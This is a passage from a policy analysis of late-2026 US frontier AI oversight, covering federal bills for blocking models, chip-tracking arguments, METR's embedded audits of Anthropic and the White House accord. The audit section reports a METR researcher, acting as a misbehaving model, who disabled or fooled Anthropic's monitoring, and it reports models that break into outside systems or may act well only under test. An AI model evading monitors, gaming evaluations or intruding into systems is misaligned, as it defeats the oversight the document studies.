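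If the prediction is right, rejecting a statute leaves the government's power to block models without limits. Under a well-drafted law, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would have had to say on 12 June which standard Fable failed, show Anthropic the evidence and defend the decision before someone outside his department. The law could also have required him to compare Fable with models already on the market, which was the main point in dispute.

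Even with a new power, however, Commerce could still use export controls and the White House could still call a developer. To replace improvised intervention, a statute would need a clause making it the only way to block a release on safety grounds. Without one, a company could still cite *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills. Justice Robert Jackson reasoned that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. That argument would help less against export controls, because Congress authorized those too.

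### Amodei's aviation model

Dario Amodei proposed a blocking power in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published on 10 June, two days before the order against his company. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan (2026) summarises the plan as a testing system like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The government could block a model that failed its tests, or reverse a deployment. Amodei also called for protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

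Aviation law offers one way to provide that protection. In an emergency, the FAA can suspend an airline's certificate immediately. The airline then has 48 hours to ask the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, to decide whether the emergency is real. The board must answer within five days and decide the full appeal within 60. On that timetable, Anthropic could have had an outside ruling on the emergency by 19 June. Instead, it had to negotiate with the department that had issued the order, and the order lasted until 30 June.

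The comparison is weaker on standards. Aviation regulators can test a wing against known loads, but Khan notes that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of its successors. She says the same is true even of tests for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. A regulator could start with the dangers it can measure best, but it would have to admit that passing those tests does not rule out the others.

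OpenAI's own blueprint for a federal law, published on 2 June, would require CAISI to evaluate a model before release but would not let CAISI block it. Anthropic also seems to have later lobbied for less than Amodei called for in his essay. In October Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act then before Congress and argued that it could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it already was. His criticism is a reason to read Anthropic's draft carefully, but the case for a blocking power no longer depends on Anthropic, since members of Congress have proposed tougher bills.

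### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals under consideration in early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of these proposals, on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act in a 3 December release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, which its sponsors outlined in Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

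| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block | Commerce secretary, by emergency order (July version) | Government, by withholding approval | Commerce secretary |
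| What triggers action | Imminent catastrophic risk (July version) | A planned release of an advanced model | A planned internal or external deployment, or a serious and immediate danger |
| Time limits | 180 days to write the main rules (July version); none described for reviews | None described | Emergency orders almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months; none described for reviews |
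| Appeal | None described | None described | Due process promised, without details |
| State law | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive | Stronger state laws survive |

"None described" means Hashim and colleagues mention no such provision, though the full text may contain one. Deadlines and appeals matter because without them a developer could wait indefinitely for a decision or have no way to challenge it.

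FRONTIER leaves developers the most freedom because it sets no binding federal safety standards. In the July version, according to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a new under secretary for AI security would write the rules, receive incident reports and license the verification organisations. The summary counts theft of a model's weights or loss of control as a critical safety incident without mentioning injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could qualify even if nobody was hurt. California's law would often miss such a case. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, the secretary's emergency orders could also cover models used only inside a company. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours the bill, says the power is for imminent catastrophic risk.

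MONITOR would create a full licensing system, requiring approval for every advanced model before release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Schiff had argued in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that Congress could not leave AI companies to regulate themselves, and called independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas.

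SAFE is the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally, which would address much of the gap that Kwon and Casper identified. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. CAISI could also require a company to limit the inputs to its models' development or how fast their capabilities grow, and to keep a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would effectively let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

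SAFE's weakness is its timetable. The secretary would get emergency powers almost at once, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. The secretary could therefore halt a model before most of the tests and standards meant to guide the decision were in force. This would improve on what happened in June because the secretary would have a law written for the purpose, but it would do little about the shortage of evidence.

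All three December bills leave stricter state laws in place, which avoids a fight that had damaged earlier bills. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. The July version of FRONTIER kept a narrower override of new state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and the September Senate draft would also have overridden state AI laws. Khan warns that if Congress cancels state laws before a federal system works, developers will face neither. The December bills avoid this gap, though a developer might have to satisfy a federal regulator and several stricter states at once.

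### Could governments lose the ability to restrain AI?

In *The Closing Window* (August 2026), Peter Barnett makes a stronger argument for acting early. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to.

His answer depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 advanced chips, and governments can find data centres of that size, but the finished model can run on a few chips. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model.

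Barnett therefore thinks governments have to prevent the training of "catastrophically dangerous" models. He includes models that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to develop such a system, or be modified to do either. Under the system he describes, states would ban training runs that use more than a set amount of computation. They would also gather large groups of chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would make the limit less effective, and check that other states were doing the same.

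He lists 15 developments that could make this impossible or much harder. Four are reversible, such as AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to places governments cannot track and society's growing dependence on AI. He considers the other five almost impossible to undo, including the training or release of a catastrophically dangerous model and continued progress in algorithms, which lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

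Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress reduces the computing needed to train a given model by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If training a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today, in two years it would take about 11,000 at the slow rate and 28 at the fast one. A government could still find 11,000 chips, but it would probably miss 28. He concludes that nobody may be able to recognise the point of no return, so governments should act before they are sure they need to.

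He wants them to take relatively inexpensive steps now that keep stronger restrictions possible later. His analysis suggests starting with a record of where AI chips are, while most of the computing power is still in relatively few large data centres. Governments could also track chip production while a few factories make nearly all the advanced chips.

On this argument, MONITOR's approval step just before release would come late, because the model would already be dangerous inside the company and someone could steal it. SAFE comes closer to addressing this danger because it covers internal deployment and could limit growth in capabilities during development. None of the three would provide the international verification that Barnett thinks lasting restraint requires.

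Barnett's full system would also be far more restrictive than any of the bills, since it would ban some training and limit research. Someone who thinks catastrophically dangerous models are unlikely, or that defences will keep up with them, has little reason to accept those restrictions. Barnett acknowledges that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less assurance. Tracking chips is easier to justify because it gives governments information without stopping anyone from training a model.

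### Limits on what an agency can do

The Supreme Court has made it harder for federal agencies to find large new powers in old laws. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it required clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a question of vast economic and political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Both decisions support the case for a new law, but they make vague drafting risky. If Congress let Commerce block models that pose "severe risks" without defining the term, courts would have to decide what it meant. Khan says OpenAI's blueprint does not define it.

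The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a draft of a binding rule, consider public comments and give reasons for the final version. Khan notes that OpenAI's blueprint asks for institutions that can update their standards as AI changes but does not mention this process. Congress passed a law in 2022 on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents had to be reported. FRONTIER allows 180 days for three sets of rules, which looks optimistic by comparison.

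Congress could reduce the delay by writing the basic test for blocking into the statute. The test might be whether a model would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, compared with models already available. The agency would then need rules mainly for procedure. A decision to block one model would be an order, which the agency would have to support with evidence and reasons but could issue without public consultation. An agency can also skip consultation on a rule for "good cause" when delay would do harm, though courts read that exception narrowly.

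The same law provides some of the protection Amodei asked for. Courts can overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" decisions, so an agency that blocked one model and approved a similar one would have to explain the difference. Export control law exempts most of Commerce's decisions from this kind of review, so a developer blocked under an ordinary statute would have better grounds for a challenge than Anthropic had in June.

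### Is approval a restraint on speech?

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anyone has heard or read it, and American courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's national security claims. A developer could argue that an approval requirement is a prior restraint on its code, its model's weights or the model's answers.

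The closest precedent is *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), in which a federal appeals panel held that source code was speech and that the export licensing rules for encryption code were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the court ruled again. A developer's claim that model weights are speech is weaker, because programmers read source code and exchange ideas through it, while nobody can read the billions of numbers in a model's weights that way. Whether a model's answers are protected speech is also unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as protected.

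Whether a block survives a free-speech challenge could depend on what the regulator tests for. Blocking a model because it can break into computer networks by itself restricts something the model does. The developer has a stronger speech claim if the model is blocked for explaining how to make a pathogen, because the government is then objecting to the content of an answer. A law that let officials reject models for their political views would be very hard to defend.

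Courts have also allowed some advance approval systems with enough safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a short, fixed period for the censor's decision and a prompt court ruling, with the burden of proof on the censor. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court set an easier test for permits that do not depend on the content of speech, but still required adequate standards and effective judicial review. A blocking law with clear criteria, a deadline and quick access to a judge would have a reasonable chance under either decision. Without these safeguards, MONITOR's universal approval requirement would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge than an emergency power used against one model, because it would hold back every advanced model until officials acted.

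### Deadlines when the evaluator is short of staff

A testing deadline protects developers from endless delay, but the evaluator needs enough staff to meet it. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model if CAISI had not finished testing in time. Khan points out that the requirement would therefore bind developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to test models on time. The plan she was criticising would not let CAISI block a release, but a regulator with that power would face the same staff shortage.

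Suppose, for illustration, that developers submit 30 models a year and that each review takes ten engineers six weeks. The reviews would require 1,800 weeks of work a year, or 40 engineers working 45 weeks each. Employing 40 engineers would use up nearly all of CAISI's 2026 budget. With only 20, the agency would finish 15 reviews a year. The other 15 models would be released without review if the law treated the agency's silence as approval. If silence counted as refusal instead, the backlog would reach 30 models after two years, and a model submitted then would wait two years for its review.

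Khan notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so government testing could be faster and more independent than a private system built from scratch. SAFE uses government testing, and its evaluators could start before a company asked to deploy a model. Congress could also charge developers fees to pay for reviewers, as it has done with drug companies since 1992. Congress could allow one extension if the evaluator explained in writing what it still needed to test, and reserve full reviews for models whose early results showed a large jump in ability.

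These measures would help only if the office could hire the people to carry them out. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the July version of that bill for establishing the office in a single line. SAFE's 18-month delay would give CAISI time to hire. Congress could shorten the wait by paying for testers and computers now, since CAISI needs no new law to run voluntary tests.

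## The case for independent auditors

A stronger CAISI and a legal blocking power both depend on the government hiring specialists it has struggled to attract. Supporters of third-party audits would instead rely on specialists already doing this work at nonprofits and private firms, who could start before Congress passes a law.

### Sending evaluators into the companies

In *Send them in*, the policy writer Anton Leicht argues that the US government should secure outside evaluators permanent access to frontier companies. A few evaluators would work inside each company, where they could read internal messages and logs and question executives. They would investigate incidents when the government asked and check the company's safety practices the rest of the time. Leicht wants them to oversee the whole company because companies make many dangerous decisions, such as how to set up a training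 run, long before they have a product to test.

Leicht thinks private evaluators are better suited to this job than officials. Organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, already have expertise that the government lacks. They don't belong to any of the departments competing to run AI policy, so their expertise would remain useful whichever department won. Safety staff at the companies know them and talk to them openly. He also objects to placing government officials inside private companies, and considers outside evaluators the least intrusive way to get the necessary access.

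Like supporters of a blocking power, he expects officials to act after the next serious incident whether or not they have a suitable law, and he wants to give them a better option than another export control order. If an evaluator had already been working inside Anthropic on 12 June, they could have started repeating Amazon's attack that day and reported the results to the White House.

Some evidence suggests that auditors can start quickly. Dario Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work, and METR published its first findings from this deeper access on 5 November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company gave the six evaluators equipment and office space.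 About two months passed between Amodei's promise and METR's first findings, while most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

But METR could move fast because Anthropic invited it in. CAISI might have started just as quickly with the same invitation, and a developer that dislikes auditors can keep them out. In the short term, Leicht proposes that White House officials phone companies and tell them to cooperate. He expects companies to comply rather than find out what happens if they refuse. He calls this objectionable but sees no better option until Congress acts. His proposal would make auditors' access depend on the same informal pressure that led OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

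### Licensed auditors and the Illinois law

A statute could replace ad hoc government intervention with independent audits. Under the draft Great American AI Act, CAISI would license private bodies to audit developers. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills also rely on independent verification organisations. In such a system, the government decides who is qualified and what an audit should establish, and it can withdraw the licence of an auditor that does poor work. The licensed bodies develop the methods. Leicht notes that a few states, including California, have adopted versions of this system.

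Illinois became the first state to require audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. Large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The requirement applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins, a law firm. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

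The law takes effect in two stages. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that developers' disclosures to the state and whistleblower protections begin on 1 January 2027. The duties to have a safety framework and an audit begin a year later, so an approach that could work quickly will not start until 2028.

The law could still affect developers well beyond Illinois. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimate Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so leaving all three would be expensive for a developer.

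Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the requirement as safety audits of frontier models. The other firms, including Wilson Sonsini, describe narrower audits that check whether a developer complied with the law. Illinois based its law largely on those of California and New York, and in California each company sets its own danger thresholds. If Illinois allows the same, a company with lax thresholds could still pass the audit. The fines are also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the smallest covered company's revenue.

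Testing a model does not show whether its developer followed its own safety procedures. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June, METR (2026) published results from running it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, though the tasks were too easy to establish the upper limit of its abilities. The results were of little use to officials three days later, because METR had studied the model's research ability and the officials were worried about hacking.

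A company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model if they miss the danger. It can also have a fairly harmless model and careless procedures, which will matter more when the next model is stronger. An audit of a frontier developer should therefore include some model testing, but also examine how the company decides what to test and what it does with the results.

### How an audit works

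No standard method exists yet, but METR's work with developers shows what the main steps involve:

1. The auditor and the company agree on which models, dangers and dates the audit covers. They can include models that no customer has used. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally.
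2. The company provides access to its models, documents and staff. For a September assessment of Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic employee and ten business days of access to the model.
3. The auditor checks the evidence and, where possible, produces its own. METR (2026) describes how one of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring with modest effort. Monitors that also covered the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do the same.
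4. The auditor decides whether the company's conclusion is right, and separately whether its evidence supports it. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. But METR found the company's evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.
5. The company checks the draft for secrets and the auditor publishes the report. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to tell readers when its findings depended on redacted material.
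6. The company responds. METR's May review recommended larger and more detailed staff surveys, but METR had no power to insist. A law could set a deadline for fixing each serious problem, have the auditor check the fix and send unresolved problems to a regulator.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can also uncover problems. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models broke into outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling transcripts for METR in August found a set that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in, dating from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. This is some of the best evidence for audits, because Anthropic had already investigated and published its findings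 but had missed a case.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), a 186-page document published in August, includes a long argument about misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several other kinds of misalignment. It concluded that the overall risk was low.

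In October, three METR researchers reviewed Anthropic's argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from the internal version of the section, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because they had arranged it before METR's team gained employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

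Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk in July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put less weight on Anthropic's training and safeguards. Their conclusion is therefore less reassuring about later models, since greater capability would remove the main reason for it.

They also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A clean result is weak evidence of safety if a dangerous model would probably have produced it too. Anthropic itself listed some related weaknesses, including the possibility that its models recognise tests more often than it believes, which could allow them to behave well only while being tested.

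After seeing the withheld examples, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report would therefore have had too much confidence in monitoring, one of the main safeguards.

The part of the report about AI research had a similar problem. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed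 that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

This could have happened without Anthropic lying. A company has good reasons to keep some examples private, since a detailed account of what its monitors miss would help people evade the monitors. But readers cannot tell whether a missing passage contained a trade secret or bad news, so a company's public report is better evidence when it admits a problem than when it reports none. The versions do not always differ much, though. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR stated that redacted information was unimportant to its conclusions except where noted.

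Auditors would not need a huge budget to compare the full and published versions of every risk report and state publicly whether the omitted material would change a reasonable reader's conclusion. California's SB 53 does not require anyone outside the company to make that comparison.

### Who pays and who chooses

METR assessed Mythos 5.1 under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose by criticising Anthropic. Anthropic says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But its list of evaluators also includes Accenture, a consultancy that has a separate business partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's clients. Rules on auditor independence exist to prevent this kind of tie, even though Accenture may do careful work.

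An auditor's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify a financial auditor. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority and a bank cannot remove them.

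METR's published criticism of Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this objection, since an organisation that simply protected Anthropic would not have called the company's evidence far from adequate. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end the arrangement after a report it disliked. Leicht also thinks the risk of capture is greatest while companies can choose whether to have an evaluator. He expects evaluators to become more willing to confront companies once the government makes their work mandatory.

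Credit rating agencies are a warning about auditors paid by the companies whose products they assess. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch graded bonds backed by pools of home loans. The banks that created the bonds paid for the grades and could switch agencies if they expected a better grade elsewhere. The agencies also relied heavily on information from the banks without checking it. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, set up by Congress, found that Moody's had given its top grade to 30 mortgage securities every working day in 2006. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of them.

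Official recognition made the problem worse. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had recognised certain rating agencies since 1975, and many financial rules relied on their grades. Banks therefore needed a grade from a recognised agency even if investors doubted its quality. Licences for AI auditors could create the same guaranteed demand, especially if developers needed an auditor's approval to release a model and could choose the most lenient auditor.

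A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors and paying them from a charge on developers. The US Senate voted for a similar system for credit ratings in 2010, but the final law only ordered a study. Such a system should be easier to run for AI, since the regulator would assign auditors to a handful of companies rather than rating agencies to thousands of bonds. Rotating auditors regularly would also keep them from becoming too close to one company.

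METR differs from the rating agencies in several ways. It publishes its reasoning and its disagreements, while the agencies gave each bond a single grade that investors could use without reading anything else. No American rule yet requires a developer to obtain METR's approval. But AI auditors may be harder to keep honest than rating agencies. Missed payments eventually showed that the agencies had misrated thousands of bonds. AI catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor could approve weak safety practices for years before anyone noticed.

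### Liability for a missed danger

An auditor that faces no penalty for its mistakes has less reason to be careful, but one that could lose everything may refuse to work. The SEC faced this problem in July 2010, when a new law exposed rating agencies to more liability for credit ratings that appeared in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies refused to let issuers use their ratings in these documents, which threatened to stop public sales of bonds backed by assets such as car loans. Within days, SEC staff suspended the requirement that the documents for those bonds include ratings.

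AI auditors could face enormous claims if they missed a danger that led to a catastrophe on the scale California's law covers. A nonprofit could not pay for such a disaster, and an insurer would have little history to use in setting a price. It would make more sense to hold auditors liable, up to a limit, for negligence and false statements, and to leave most of the liability with the developer, which decides whether to release the model and earns the money from it. Auditors' approval should not protect a developer that hid evidence from them.

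### Are there enough auditors?

Leicht says METR comes closest to being able to do the whole job. He thinks that Apollo Research, another AI safety group, is moving towards that and that the others have narrower skills. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and is in early talks with several more organisations. The White House accord of September 2026, in which companies promised to use outside auditors or evaluators, will increase demand further.

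Few people have the skills to audit frontier AI developers. If five developers each needed a team of six, as METR has at Anthropic, auditors would need roughly 30 such people, close to the 36 people Stan counted in the EU AI Office's evaluation unit. Adding a second team from another organisation at each company, to catch mistakes the first team missed or made, would raise the number to 60. The Illinois requirement gives audit firms until 2028 to train people, but many of the best candidates already work for the companies they would have to audit.

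Private auditors may recruit faster than a federal agency because they can set their own salaries, but they would still compete with CAISI, the EU AI Office and the developers for many of the same people. Leicht accepts that someone has to oversee the auditors. The government would need some of those same people to do this, because an official who cannot judge an audit would have to trust the auditor as officials now trust the company.

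## The case against a mandatory approval step

The Trump administration and its free-market critics both oppose a law requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model, but they disagree about how much power the president should have instead. The administration wants officials to cooperate with companies voluntarily and keep emergency powers for rare cases. The critics think this arrangement already works like a licensing system, and they want Congress to limit it.

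### Cooperation first, emergency powers in reserve

In *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) say the administration wants to contain the security risks of powerful models and to avoid rules so heavy that the United States loses the technology race to China. A voluntary framework suits both aims because officials can revise it as models change, without going back to Congress. It is also quick to write. Executive Order 14409 allowed 60 days, and the White House met the deadline, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.

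Officials have defended emergency powers mostly by defending the June order. David Sacks presented it as a reluctant last resort, and Jeffrey Kessler of BIS suggested that having such tools available gives companies a reason to come forward. On this view, most developers will cooperate, so an approval step would slow all of them down to deal with the rare one that refuses.

Sam Altman's account of the GPT-5.6 release is the most favourable from a company that went through the process. In June he called the limited preview "bad news". After the general release in July, Axios reported, he called the process productive and told CNBC that it was OpenAI's "first time through it", so both sides would learn how to improve it. OpenAI evidently found a delay of about two weeks tolerable. But Altman would need the same officials' goodwill for his next model, which gave him a reason to be polite. OpenAI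 had also called for mandatory government testing in its June blueprint, so his praise does not support keeping the process voluntary.

### The framework completed in August

A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests and the thresholds for covered models were classified. The framework itself was unclassified, but the White House kept it private. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, and staff from more than ten companies went to the White House the next day to discuss the final version.

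The public knows about the White House guidelines mainly through people who spoke to reporters anonymously. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that the White House asks developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking ability to submit them for testing before release. Companies and officials could interpret "state-of-the-art" differently. Ramkumar's sources expected the guidelines to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought SpaceX and Meta might fall outside them. Open-weight models are exempt, which is easiest to defend while they remain less capable than the best closed models.

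Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that opposes the concentration of presidential power, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the two sides reached an agreement that month, but that the administration then declined to produce the main documents.

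The refusal came with an index of what the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the 30 records, which total only 60 pages:

- **The framework.** It is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- **A draft of an executive order on AI security, dated 24 May.** The government cites this as the record covering the framework's legal authority.
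- **Twenty-eight messages to AI companies.** Dated between 25 June and 17 September, they identify the "trusted partners" cleared to use a covered model before its release.

The first of those messages was sent the day before OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview, five weeks before the framework existed. Officials were therefore already deciding which customers could get early access to a model, and they were still doing so in mid-September.

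The government's stated reasons for secrecy include national security and the confidentiality of companies' customer lists. Some secrecy is reasonable, because developers who knew the exact tests could train a model to do well on them, and an attacker could learn which abilities officials worry about most. It is much harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which official makes the decision, how long a review may last or how a company can object. The government also relied on an exemption for classified information, although Constantin had reported in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or it may contain some classified details.

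Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, lists other unknowns in his Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions* (2026). One is whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. That matters to Britain because UK AISI relies on developers being free to share their models.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House later listed as SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

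1. Internal controls monitor models during training and use for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. They should also prevent models from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outsiders.

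The accord covers what people do with models, but unlike the reported framework, it also covers training and what models do on their own. The companies had good reason to promise this, because the break-ins that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July happened during testing, before any release review would have applied.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that he also praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Sacks presented the accord as companies accepting responsibility for safety. Dario Amodei also signed it, but told reporters that it was only "a start". The accord's text leaves room for later laws or regulations. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that month, 73 percent of respondents worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm (The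 Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

The accord set no dates, but in December the companies agreed some with the Super Intelligence Force, the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company should have an internal safety team and an external auditor, and should announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee.

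These deadlines are short because they leave the difficult decisions to the companies. A developer can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, since the audit has no completion deadline. The January standards are internal, so six companies could each adopt different ones. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until about 12 February, to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models, and did not discuss new laws or rules. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force should build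 a last-resort defense* (Wasinger and Yang, 2026) notes that the task force's remit reportedly includes how companies report AI incidents and how Washington responds.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. This could fix one of the most obvious problems in June, when officials had no set procedure for handling Amazon's warning.

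Michael's department is an awkward recipient, however, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon might make the company hesitate to send it an early, uncertain report of a flaw. The task force's leaders also warned companies that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated". Without a published definition of "late", a cautious company might report every minor problem, while another might wait for legal advice before reporting anything.

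### Licensing without its protections?

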